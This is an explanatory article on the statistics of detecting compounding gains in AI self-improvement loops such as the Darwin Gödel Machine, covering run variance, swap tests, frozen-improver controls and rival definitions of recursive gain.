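# Statistical power for detecting compounding in noisy self-improvement experiments

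## What is a self-improvement experiment, and what does statistical power mean for it?

A self-improvement experiment lets an AI system change part of itself, measures whether the change helped, and continues from the changed version. In search-based experiments, the agent changes its own code or scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control logic that let a language model carry out tasks. The agent proposes a rewrite, a benchmark scores the result, the search keeps rewrites that score well, and the improved agent helps make the next proposal.

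If a better agent is also better at rewriting agents, progress could compound, with each generation more able to produce the next. But scores could also rise over a run because an unchanged rewriting process kept finding useful edits, or because the search picked lucky scores out of many noisy ones. Runs of the same loop end at different scores, and few experimenters have the budget for many runs. How many runs are needed to tell these explanations apart is a question of statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a stated size when the effect is real.

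### The loop, step by step

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is decades old. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical design, would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. In 2025, the company Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which tries the change and measures the score instead of requiring a proof, as Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains.

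A run starts from one simple coding agent, a language model with a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and overwriting files. Only the code around the model changes during the run. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues from GitHub, the starting agent solved 20.0% of the tasks.

Each iteration begins when the program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate language model reads the log of a task the parent failed and writes a request for one general improvement to the agent, phrased like an issue for a software engineer. The parent then carries out the request on a copy of its own code. In the SWE-bench experiment, the resulting child attempts ten tasks, mainly to show that it still works, and then 50 more if it passes. A child that solves over 40% of those 60 and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to 200 tasks in all. Any child that can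 still edit code joins the archive and can become a parent, even if it scored below its own parent.

The score matters most in the choice of parents. An agent that solves a share $a$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children gets the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}} \times \frac{1}{1+n}$$

and the program draws parents in proportion to these weights. A childless agent at 50% has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent at 20% has about 0.047. Once the 50% agent has nine working children its weight falls to 0.05, so the weaker agent's chance is then nearly as good. A simpler loop would keep only the incumbent, the best-scoring agent so far, and always build on that. The DGM's developers wanted to avoid this because a poor agent sometimes leads somewhere. The ancestors of their best SWE-bench agent include two that scored worse than their own parents.

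The changes are ordinary software engineering. One let a child view part of a file instead of all of it. Another made a different child check its answer and try again if the answer was empty or altered only the test files.

After 80 iterations, the best agent in the archive solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The developers ran a frozen-improver control, in which the starting agent wrote every modification, so the agents could improve but the improver could not. The control reached 39.0% on SWE-bench and 28.0% on the Polyglot search tasks.

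The SWE-bench result comes from a single full run. For Polyglot, the developers report three runs, with a mean of 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points.

### What the scores measure

An agent in such a loop works on benchmark tasks as a solver and proposes changes as an improver. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the DGM by some of the same developers, calls these roles the task agent and the meta agent. In the DGM, one coding agent does both. The DGM's developers argue that a higher benchmark score means a better improver, because rewriting one's own code is a coding task. This is plausible, but the benchmark measures only the solver, so the claim about the improver is an assumption. *Hyperagents* points out that the assumption would fail outside programming, because getting better at writing poetry, for example, would not make an agent better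 at editing its code. It adds that one part of the DGM's improver cannot get better, because the step that writes the improvement requests is fixed.

A development score is one the loop uses to choose which changes to keep or build on, while a held-out score comes from tasks that played no part in any choice during the run. The DGM's Polyglot results give some idea of how far the two can differ. The gain was 24 points on the search tasks and 16.5 on the full benchmark. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), a census of how self-improvement studies evaluate their claims, notes that the DGM's full scores include tasks from the search, so even the smaller figure is not strictly held out. Cleaner evidence comes from testing the finished agents on a benchmark they did not evolve on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, against 14.2% for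 the starting agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot showed a much smaller gain on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

A third distinction is between re-evaluating a finished agent and rerunning the loop that produced it. Running the finished DGM agent on SWE-bench a hundred times would measure that agent's score very precisely, but it would not show where a second run of the loop would end. The second run would make different early edits, build on them, and arrive at a different agent. Only complete reruns from the start show how much the outcome varies, so Chen and colleagues do not count repeated evaluation of one evolved system as evidence that a loop works repeatably. Of the 90 studies in their census that describe their own system as recursive self-improvement, 73% report a single run or do not give the number of runs.

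### The statistics, in ten runs

A small invented example can explain the statistical terms. A laboratory runs a loop five times with the improver free to change and five times with it frozen, then measures the final agent of each run on held-out tasks.

| Arm | Held-out scores of the five runs (%) | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improver free to change | 38, 46, 48, 46, 42 | 44 | 4 |
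| Improver frozen | 46, 38, 36, 38, 42 | 40 | 4 |

The standard deviation between runs describes how far a typical run lands from the mean. Calculating it involves squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding the squares (64 in both arms), dividing by one less than the number of runs, and taking the square root. It is a property of the loop, so adding runs will not make it smaller on average.

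The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, does shrink with more runs. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 4/√5, or about 1.8 points. The difference between the arms combines the uncertainty of both means, so its standard error is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points.

The measured difference is 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.8 to 9.8 points. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference in 95% of repeated experiments. The margin on each side is 2.31 standard errors, rather than the 1.96 used for large samples, because the laboratory had to estimate the standard deviation from only ten runs. The free improver may add almost ten points, or it may do slight harm.

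A significance test reduces the same question to a yes-or-no decision. The null hypothesis is that both arms have the same expected score. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true, and here it is about 0.15. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis only when the p-value is below 0.05, so the laboratory cannot claim an effect.

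The convention fixes the false positive rate, so if the assumptions of the test hold, one comparison in twenty between identical systems will look like a real difference. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, a tutorial for reinforcement learning researchers, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of five runs of the same program on a simulated running task and got a p-value of 0.031. A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, and researchers in that field often say "seed" for "run". *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) had already described a similar case, in which ten runs that differed only in their seeds were split into two groups of five.

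Power concerns the opposite mistake, missing an effect that exists. The chance of missing an effect depends on its size relative to the noise, so statisticians use the standardised effect size, *d*, which is the difference between two means divided by the standard deviation between runs. In the example, *d* is 4/4, or 1, which many fields would call a large effect. If the true *d* is also 1, five runs per arm give a power of about 29%, so if a hundred laboratories repeated the experiment, about seventy would report no significant difference.

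The minority of laboratories that did find a significant result would overstate the effect. With this much spread, a measured difference is significant only if it is above 5.8 points, which is about 45% larger than the true effect of 4 points.

Colas and colleagues showed the effect of adding runs in a second comparison, this time between two versions of an algorithm that differed in design. With five seeds per version, the p-value was 0.1. From the spread of those runs, they calculated that a one-sided test would miss a difference of the observed size 51% of the time with five seeds and 19% of the time with ten. When they ran ten seeds per version, the p-value fell to 0.0037.

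The same arithmetic applies to the DGM. Its developers take the standard deviation of 2.3 points over three Polyglot runs as a sign that results are consistent. If scores are normally distributed across runs, the 95% interval for the mean is about 35% to 46%. Three runs also give a very imprecise estimate of the standard deviation, and values from 1.2 to 14 points are compatible with the data. The loop may well be stable, but three runs are too few to establish that. On SWE-bench there was only one run, so the spread between runs can't be estimated and the 11-point gap between the DGM and its frozen-improver control has no standard error.

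### What depends on the answer

Compounding matters because it changes the forecast. Suppose loops each gain 2 points in their first generation, on a scale with no ceiling, and differ only in their later gains.

| Gain per generation | Total after 5 generations | Total after 20 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks by 10% each time | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| Stays at 2 points | 10 | 40 |
| Grows by 10% each time | 12.2 | 115 |

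The shrinking loop never passes 20 points, while the growing one has no limit. After five generations, though, they are only 4 points apart, a difference the laboratory above would usually miss. Short experiments have the least power to distinguish the two loops because the forecasts are still close together.

Zhang and colleagues write about turning scientific progress from a human-paced process into an autonomously accelerating one, but they state that their own experiments do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement. A society that expected gains to accelerate would prepare differently for the benefits and dangers of systems that rewrite themselves than one that expected gains to level off.

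But repeating runs is expensive. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning for language models, estimates that an experiment needs 16 runs per arm for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gain when the standard deviation is also about 5 points (*d* = 1). One DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost roughly $22,000, and one run of the frozen-improver control cost about $10,000. Sixteen of each would cost about half a million dollars, and the DGM runs would take about 32 weeks if done one after another. Scoring one agent on 60 tasks cost about $5 on Polyglot, the benchmark on which the developers repeated the run, compared with about $350 on SWE-bench.

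## What would count as compounding, and which comparison can show it?

The choice of comparison comes before the number of runs, because extra runs only narrow the interval around whatever quantity the experiment measures. If that quantity would be the same whether or not the improver had got better, extra runs would not help detect compounding.

### Five claims about one loop

Papers on self-improvement loops make five kinds of claim, which Chen and colleagues separate because each needs its own evidence.

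| Claim | Evidence that suffices | Evidence that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Better product: the final agent beats the starting agent | Held-out scores of both agents at equal budget, from a grader independent of the one that guided the search | A higher development score; a count of accepted changes |
| Accumulation: performance rises over successive generations | A held-out score for every generation on a fixed set of tasks | Development scores for each generation; a held-out test only at the end |
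| Repeatability: the loop produces gains again when rerun | Two or more complete runs with held-out scores, their spread and a stated target quantity | Repeated evaluation of one finished agent |
| Improver gain: a later improver produces better successors than an earlier one | A swap test, with both improvers working from the same starting agent at equal budget | A better final agent; an improver that can edit itself; a frozen-improver control alone |
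| Compounding: improver gains grow | Repeated swap tests over a stated horizon, with the total cost | Accelerating development scores; a few successful generations |

One of these claims can hold while another fails. A loop can end well in every run even if its scores fall in some generations, and a later improver can beat an earlier one from the same starting point even if the run that produced it made no overall progress.

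A loop can also produce a better product, accumulation and repeatability with an improver that never changes. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system in which an outer-loop agent rewrites the code of a research agent and keeps the rewrites that score best. The outer-loop agent remained the same human-engineered program throughout the eight-day main run. The loop still accepted seven of its 99 proposed rewrites, and the final agent beat the starting one on four benchmarks not used in the search.

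### Improver gain as a quantity

Let $s$ be a starting agent, considered only as a solver of tasks, and let $I$ be an improver. Chen and colleagues write $g(s, I)$ for the expected held-out gain when $I$ works on $s$ with a fixed budget. It is an expected value because the same improver, given the same agent twice, will propose different edits. A later improver $I'$ shows an improver gain over an earlier improver $I$ when

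$$g(s, I') > g(s, I)$$

with the same starting agent and the same budget on both sides. Researchers may use one starting agent or average over several, but they need to state which. They also need to name what they held equal, since two improvers that make the same number of proposals can differ widely in tokens, computing time and cost.

The definition assumes that any improver can work on any agent. That is easy to arrange when the improver is a separate module. It is also possible in the DGM, as its frozen-improver control showed.

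Compounding concerns a whole series of improvers $I_0, I_1, I_2, \ldots$ tested from the same start. Suppose four successive improvers gain 4, 5, 5 and 5 points. The improver got better once and then stopped, so nothing compounded. With gains of 4, 5, 6 and 7 points, the improver gains continue at one point each time. With 4, 5, 7 and 11 points, the improver gains grow from 1 to 2 to 4 points. A laboratory that tested only $I_0$ and $I_1$ would get the same result in all three cases.

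### Why more runs of the same loop cannot settle it

A run begins with agent $s_0$ and its improver $I_0$, and the observed gain averages $g(s_0, I_0)$. The accepted change produces a new agent $s_1$ and a new improver $I_1$, so the next gain averages $g(s_1, I_1)$. In a table with a row for each agent and a column for each improver, the run fills in only the diagonal, but measuring improver gain requires comparing two cells in the same row.

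Chen and colleagues prove that further runs cannot fill the gap if each agent determines its improver. An ordinary DGM run meets this condition because solver and improver are the same code. Write $\phi(s)$ for the improver that comes with agent $s$. Whatever effects improvers really have, imagine a second world in which every improver, put to work on $s$, does exactly as well as $\phi(s)$ would:

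$$\tilde g(s, I) = g(s, \phi(s)) \quad \text{for every } I.$$

In this second world, no improver is better than any other. But a run only pairs each agent with its own improver, and for those pairs the gain and the next agent are the same in both worlds. The two worlds therefore produce the same data with the same probabilities, from any starting agents and over any number of runs, so no analysis of the data can show which world produced it.

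Suppose agents A and B both score zero, and any improver raises A's score by 0.1 and B's by 0.8. If a run happens to pair the earlier improver with A and the later one with B, its gains rise from 0.1 to 0.8 even though the improvers are equally good. The table compares this case with another explanation for the same gains, in which the later improver is eight times as good and the starting agent makes no difference.

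| Starting agent | Improver | Gain if only the agent matters | Gain if only the improver matters | Does the run show it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Earlier | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |
| A | Later | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| B | Earlier | 0.8 | 0.1 | No |
| B | Later | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes |

A thousand runs would estimate 0.1 and 0.8 precisely but provide no data on the two rows where the explanations differ. Adjusting for the starting score would not help either, since both agents score zero. One of them might fail every task because of a single file-saving bug that almost any improver could fix.

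It is just as easy to miss real compounding, because an agent's gains can shrink as it nears the top of its benchmark even while the improver keeps getting better.

The proof depends on each agent being paired with only one improver. If chance led some runs to different improvers on the same agent, a few rows of the table would have more than one entry. An experimenter could create such entries deliberately by assigning improvers to agents at random. An analyst could also assume a formula for how gains depend on the agent, but then the conclusion about the improver would depend on whether the formula is right.

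### What each comparison estimates

The before-and-after curve is the easiest comparison to make, because every run produces one. With held-out scores at each generation, it estimates how much the whole loop improves the starting agent. Because it contains only diagonal entries, it cannot separate the improver's contribution from that of the agents it modified along the way.

With a frozen-improver control at equal budget, the average difference between the free and frozen arms estimates how much a loop gains over a whole run by letting its improver change. A developer deciding whether to build a self-editing improver would want to know this gain, and the DGM's 11-point gap on SWE-bench is a single-run estimate of it.

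The control doesn't compare two improvers on the same agent. After the first few changes the arms hold different agents, and the frozen improver's agent may be worse and harder to improve, or it may be easier to improve. The arms are certain to share only the starting agent, and at that point their improvers are still identical.

A widening gap between the arms does not imply compounding either. Suppose the original improver adds 2 points per generation, on a scale with no ceiling. In the free arm, the improver gets better once, after the first generation, and adds 3 points per generation from then on. The arms are 4 points apart after five generations and 19 points apart after twenty, even though the improver got better only once. On a benchmark with a ceiling, the gap can close because both arms reach the top, no matter how much better the later improvers are.

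A swap test makes the missing comparison directly. The experimenter gives each improver a copy of the same starting agent and the same budget, then tests the successors on held-out tasks. The difference in their scores estimates $g(s, I') - g(s, I)$, which compares two cells in the same row. Srikanth and colleagues call their version the ignition test. They argue that gains can turn from diminishing to accelerating only if a discovered agent runs the loop better than the agent that discovered it. They also say a new agent should take over the outer loop only after passing such a test. Both arms of their test started from AIDE₄₇, the best research agent in the first half of the main run. One arm used AIDE₄₇ in the outer loop and the other used the human-engineered agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The result was inconclusive.

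The answer holds for the chosen starting agent but may not hold for others, because an improver might be better at editing agents like the one it grew out of. For this reason, *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, recommends a crossed design, which applies both improvers to copies of each of several starting agents. It also warns against comparing along the diagonal of the agent-by-improver grid, where the agent and improver change together.

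Feedback needs the same care. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one generation as

$$X^{(k+1)} = \mathcal{I}^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)}; \Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

where $X$ is the thing the loop changes, $\mathcal{I}$ the improver and $\Phi$ the feedback it works from. All three carry the index $k$, so all three can change between generations. The robotics survey suggests two versions of the test. Giving both improvers the same feedback, such as the same logs of failed tasks, isolates how well they use it. Letting each gather its own, within equal limits, also credits a later improver for knowing which failures to look at.

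### Rival definitions of recursive gain

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of a system that gets better at improving itself to I. J. Good and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Good observed in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as growth in the capacity to improve, as distinct from better task performance. Recent authors agree on this definition but disagree about how to measure that capacity.

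Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, accepts either of two signs of recursive gain. A successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work than its producer needed, or it can make a larger improvement with the same resources. One sign can appear without the other. If a later improver finds a 3-point gain after 20 proposals and an earlier one finds the same gain after 40, a comparison of final scores after 50 proposals will show no difference. There was a hint of this pattern in the ignition test, where the arm with the discovered agent levelled off in about half as many steps, but three runs per arm were too few to establish it.

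For improvers that work partly by chance, Sunehag compares the budget each needs to have a given probability of reaching a given gain. By this measure, an improver that usually succeeds in 20 proposals but sometimes needs 200 can rank below one that reliably takes 60.

Sunehag differs more fundamentally from Chen and colleagues in judging each improvement against the system that made it. He compares diagonal entries, in which each system works on itself. In the example with agents A and B, the move from a gain of 0.1 to a gain of 0.8 could count as recursive gain under his definition, provided the first system helped to produce the second, even though a swap test would find no improver gain. An easier starting point does help a whole system progress faster, so it belongs in a measure of that speed, but it confounds a test of whether the improver caused the progress.

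There is also the question of who improved the improver. A swap test would give a positive result even if a human engineer had rewritten the improver between the two versions. Sunehag excludes this case by requiring that changing part of the producer would change how its successor comes about. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, set a stricter requirement with two links. They work with robots, where an improver studies failures and revises the procedure by which a robot learns. Suppose the improver works through a series of repairs. Call it $I_{\text{before}}$ with the knowledge it had at the outset and $I_{\text{after}}$ once it has learned from them. Let $J$ score an improver on failures it has not met: the improver turns the failures into a procedure, a robot trains with that procedure, and $J$ is how well the robot then performs. The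 first link is

$$J(I_{\text{after}}) > J(I_{\text{before}}),$$

which means that what the improver learned from past repairs makes it better at handling new failures. The second link concerns the improver's revision of itself. The experimenter has $I_{\text{after}}$ rewrite itself twice from the same record of repairs, once using what it has learned, which gives $R_{\text{with}}$, and once with that knowledge withheld, which gives $R_{\text{without}}$. The link holds if

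$$J(R_{\text{with}}) > J(I_{\text{after}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(R_{\text{with}}) > J(R_{\text{without}}).$$

In Luo and colleagues' test, the revised improver has to beat both its parent and a revision of the same parent made without the new knowledge. The first comparison rules out revisions that change nothing, and the second rules out, on average, lucky rewrites that owe nothing to experience. Freezing knowledge is a different control from freezing the improver. Luo and colleagues point out that a gain over a fixed improver shows that revising it was worthwhile, but not which acquired knowledge led to the revision. Their test is harder to run when the knowledge is in a model's weights, because experimenters can't simply remove it, whereas in loops like the DGM, which change only code, they can restore an old file.

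### Must the gains grow?

Sunehag requires recursive gains to continue along a chain of systems, and Chen and colleagues require gains that grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) sets a stricter standard still, defining self-sustaining acceleration as a growth rate that rises with the level of technology when outside inputs such as labour are held fixed. If progress follows $\dot A = cA^{\varepsilon}$, where $A$ is the level and $\dot A$ its rate of increase, the growth rate is $cA^{\varepsilon-1}$, which rises with $A$ only when the elasticity $\varepsilon$ is above 1. In the table, three processes of this form start at a level of 100 with a first gain of 10.

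| Elasticity | Three successive gains | Increase in the gain | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.0, 10.5, 11.0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 10.0%, 9.5%, 9.1% |
| 1 | 10.0, 11.0, 12.1 | 1.0, 1.1 | 10.0%, 10.0%, 10.0% |
| 1.5 | 10.0, 11.5, 13.4 | 1.5, 1.9 | 10.0%, 10.5%, 11.0% |

If the whole increase in each gain came from a better improver, the improver gains would continue at an elasticity of 0.5 and grow at an elasticity of 1. Only the process with an elasticity of 1.5 would meet the economic criterion. It seems reasonable to call all three processes compounding, provided a study states which pattern it found, because their forecasts differ so much.

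That "if" matters because the economic model has one variable for the level of technology, so it merges a better improver with a harder or easier next step. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) separates the two into a recursive gain, which is the boost that stronger AI gives to later research, and a "frontier hardness", which is the fall in the productivity of further improvement as capability advances. A swap test holds hardness constant by giving both improvers the same agent. If each new generation of agent is 30% harder to improve than the last, the improvers that gain 4, 5, 6 and 7 points from a common start would gain 4, 3.5, 2.9 and 2.4 points in the actual run, so the loop would slow down even though it passed every swap test.

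Growth is also harder to detect than persistence. Comparing two improvers requires only the difference between two means, but testing whether the improver gain has grown requires three improvers and the combination $g(s, I_2) - 2g(s, I_1) + g(s, I_0)$. If all arms are equally noisy, this combination has three times the variance of a simple difference, so equal precision requires three times as many runs in each arm.

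### The same results on different scales

Whether gains grow also depends on the units. Suppose a laboratory gives the same weak agent to four successive improvers and tests the resulting agents on a benchmark with a maximum score of 100%.

| Improver | Tasks solved | Times the failure rate has halved from 100% | Tasks solved per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I_0$ | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| $I_1$ | 75% | 2 | 3 |
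| $I_2$ | 87.5% | 3 | 7 |
| $I_3$ | 93.75% | 4 | 15 |
| Improver gains | 25, 12.5, 6.25 | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 8 |

The improver gains shrink when measured in percentage points, stay constant in halvings of the failure rate, and double each time in tasks solved per failure. None of these scales is wrong. If the same four figures were one run's scores over four generations, its progress would also appear to slow, hold steady or accelerate depending on the scale.

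The order of the improvers is the same in every column, so the claim that improver gains continue is less sensitive to the scale than the claim that they grow. But averaging over noisy runs can make even the order depend on the scale. Suppose one improver's successors always solve 70% of the tasks, while another's solve 50% in half the runs and 88% in the rest. The steady improver has the higher mean score, 70% against 69%. If each run is scored by tasks solved per failure instead, the erratic improver has the higher mean, 4.2 against 2.3. Chen and colleagues point out that, in general, a rescaling that only keeps scores in order does not preserve expected differences. They ask researchers who claim compounding to state the quantity that is supposed to grow, and it makes sense to choose that quantity before seeing the results.

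Improvers have more room to differ when the starting agent scores far below the ceiling. Sunehag notes that when scores cluster near the ceiling, the work needed to reach a given score can still separate systems. But if an improver needs 20 proposals to achieve a fixed gain, successive improvers can cut that number at most 19 times before they reach a single proposal, and any further recursive gains must come from larger improvements.

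## Where does the noise come from, and which kind of repetition reduces it?

Both the swap test and the frozen-improver control compare average scores, and chance affects those averages at several points. The search samples its proposals at random. An agent takes a different path through the same task on each attempt, a grader may score the same work differently, and a benchmark contains only some of the tasks that matter. Chance events early in a run can also change the rest of it. An experimenter can repeat the grading, the evaluation or the entire loop, and each kind of repetition averages out only part of the noise.

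### Noise in measuring a finished agent

Even after the loop ends and the final agent no longer changes, its score will vary from one evaluation to the next. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation by running coding agents built from three language models and two scaffolds ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Depending on the agent, the standard deviation of its scores was 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points, and its best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

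Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token, did not remove the variation. The software that runs language models processes requests in parallel and in changing batches, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which token the model picks. In one example at temperature zero, two attempts at a task from the Django web framework were identical for 93 tokens, then differed slightly in the wording of the model's reasoning. In one attempt, the model then searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

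Averaging over many tasks hides most of the variation between repeated runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents try to optimise programs, an agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.9 points over three rounds, but its reward on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate business software, one model's score on an expense-reimbursement task fell from 0.80 on its first attempt to 0.10 on its third, an even larger swing.

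If an agent solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and its attempts at different tasks are independent, its score on $T$ tasks has the variance

$$\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i(1-p_i).$$

Tasks that the agent always solves or never solves add no variation to its score between runs. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 31.4% of the tasks on average. If it had a 31.4% chance of solving each task, its scores would have a standard deviation of 2.1 points. The measured standard deviation was 1.0 points, because many tasks had the same result in nearly every run.

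Small benchmarks are noisier because the standard deviation of the score shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$. In the SWE-bench experiment, the median standard deviation was 1.5 points on 500 tasks. With a similar mix of predictable and unpredictable tasks, it would be about 4.3 points on 60 tasks, which is how many the DGM uses to score many of its new agents. The difference between a parent's score and a child's would then have a standard deviation of about 6 points, more than most single edits are likely to gain.

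Unit tests add little grading noise because they normally give the same verdict on the same code. Language models used as judges are less consistent, but it is hard to say by how much. *AgentLens* (2026) combines formal checks of an agent's work with a judge's scores. Across five evaluations of one agent, the combined score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, and half of the 32 test cases passed in some evaluations and failed in others. The formal checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the score. The remaining 39.5% is not all grader noise, because the judge saw different work each time. Measuring the judge's own noise would require having it score the same work repeatedly.

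The choice of tasks also adds noise. If a laboratory draws 60 tasks at random from a large pool, and the agent can solve half the pool, a single evaluation has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Evaluating the agent again on the same 60 tasks reduces only the part of this error that comes from variation between its attempts. Rerunning the loop with the same tasks doesn't reduce the rest, because every run shares it. The laboratory needs to either use more tasks or limit its claim to the ones it used. Comparisons between two arms tested on the same tasks are less affected, because an easy set raises both scores.

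### Noise in producing the agent

The search that produces an agent also adds noise, because each proposal is one sample from a language model. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, tested whether breakthroughs would recur if the model sampled again. They collected 121 runs of four systems that evolve programs for mathematical problems and programming contests, and selected 36 events in which a run had reached a new best program. For each event, they gave a language model the original prompt ten more times.

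The replays nearly always produced a working program but hardly ever the original one, and the median share of exact copies was zero. At the median, a replay reached 76% of the original score. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible without reproducing the same program.

That conclusion is stronger than the 76% figure supports, because the figure is a share of the whole score, not of the gain. In an example that they label a reversion to the parent, the replays still reached 96% of the original score. The share of replays that beat the parent would be a better measure. Replays of record scores should also fall short on average, because luck usually contributes to a record. The experiment measures only one layer, the sampling of a single proposal from a frozen search state. It does not show how the run would have continued after a different proposal.

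Results can vary much more when a whole agent build is repeated. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSWE*, asked coding agents to create or modify other agents, which is close to what an improver does in one generation. They repeated some builds three times under fixed conditions. When GPT-5.6 Sol added a feature to a tutoring agent, the results scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 out of 100 on held-out cases. When DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash built an agent for repairing software bugs, the scores were 0.0, 33.3 and 56.8. Each score averages only six cases, so some of the spread is evaluation noise. Even so, a loop that continued from the best of these agents would start very differently from one that continued from the worst.

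### Why early accidents persist

Luck in one evaluation does not carry over to a repeat evaluation of the same agent, because the attempts are independent. An accepted edit, however, stays in the code, and later proposals build on it. If the loop keeps only the incumbent, an early lucky acceptance also raises the score that every later proposal has to beat. An archive like the DGM's keeps other branches available, but it still selects high scorers as parents more often.

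A few edits can decide the outcome of a run. Pelleriti and colleagues collected runs of 100 iterations each, in which the final best program was typically only six steps from the starting program on mathematical problems and four on contest problems. Most of the other iterations went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. With so few steps leading to the best program, good and bad luck have little chance to cancel out.

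Later proposals may not make separate runs converge either. In *Mutation Without Variation* (2026), a language model repeatedly rewrote a program without selection, in 30 independent chains for each of four prompts. The chains kept returning to a small number of programs instead of producing new ones. Pelleriti and colleagues saw something similar in loops with selection, where about 30% of the lines added in a typical run were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted earlier.

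A simple model shows how much persistence matters. Let $D_k$ be the distance between one run's score and the average score of all runs after $k$ generations:

$$D_k = \lambda D_{k-1} + e_k$$

Here $e_k$ is the new luck in generation $k$, and $\lambda$ is the share of an earlier lead or deficit that survives into the next generation. If all runs start equal and the luck in each generation has a standard deviation of 2 points, the runs spread out as follows.

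| What happens to an early lead | $\lambda$ | Standard deviation between runs after 5 generations | After 20 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| It shrinks by 20% per generation | 0.8 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| It persists unchanged | 1 | 4.5 | 8.9 |
| It grows by 10% per generation | 1.1 | 5.5 | 29 |

One run's lead over another shrinks when the trailing run has easier improvements left to find, or when the leading run approaches the benchmark's maximum score. The lead grows when a better agent is also a better improver. Real compounding would therefore tend to increase the spread between runs, and the arm with the free improver could be noisier than the arm with the frozen one.

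Scores near the maximum can hide differences between runs. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (2026) reports five complete evolutionary searches per task, so it measures the variation from all the layers together. The best success rates ended between 97% and 100% on the easy task and between 87% and 100% on the medium one. Because these ranges are narrow and close to 100%, they are little help in predicting how far apart the searches would end on a harder problem. Run-to-run differences can also change which method looks best, as Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found in *Evolution or Illusion?* when they compared search strategies at one seed and at forty.

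### What a fixed seed leaves out

In *The Price of an Explanation*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues (2026) separated some of these layers by holding parts of the search fixed. In their system, a language model writes up to two initial programs to solve each of the 120 visual puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set. An evolutionary search then modifies and recombines these programs, in some versions with further calls to the model.

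In one experiment, a version with further calls was run eight times with the same initial programs and random seed. It solved between 63.3 and 68.3 puzzles, with a standard deviation of 1.86, and 23 puzzles scored differently across runs. The seed controlled the search program but not the responses from the company hosting the model.

They also tested a version with no further calls. Four repetitions from the same initial programs had a standard deviation of 0.19 puzzles. Three repetitions that each sampled new initial programs had a standard deviation of 2.24, about twelve times as large. Estimates from three or four repetitions are rough, but if the scores are normally distributed, the 95% intervals for the two standard deviations do not overlap (about 0.1 to 0.7 and 1.2 to 14). Nearly all the noise in this version came from sampling the initial programs, before the evolutionary search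 began.

### The variance model

For the final agents of a loop, two kinds of variation matter most. Suppose a laboratory completes $n$ runs and evaluates each final agent $m$ times on the same held-out tasks. The score from evaluation $j$ of run $i$ is

$$Y_{ij} = \mu + R_i + E_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the loop's expected score on those tasks, $R_i$ is how far the agent from run $i$ lies above or below it, and $E_{ij}$ is the luck of one evaluation. Write $\sigma_R^2$ for the variance of $R_i$, the run variance, and $\sigma_E^2$ for the variance of $E_{ij}$, the evaluation variance. Averaging the $m$ evaluations of one agent divides the evaluation variance by $m$ but leaves $R_i$ alone, because it is the same number in all of them. Averaging over $n$ independent runs then divides everything by $n$:

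$$\text{Var}(\bar Y) = \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{nm}$$

If the standard deviation is 4 points between runs and 2 points between evaluations of the same agent, evaluating one agent once estimates the mean with a standard error of 4.5 points. Evaluating that agent a thousand times lowers the standard error only to 4.0, because the variance between runs is still 16. Evaluating five agents from five runs once each lowers it to 2.0.

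| Source of noise | Repetition that averages it out |
|---|---|
| Grader | Grading the same work again |
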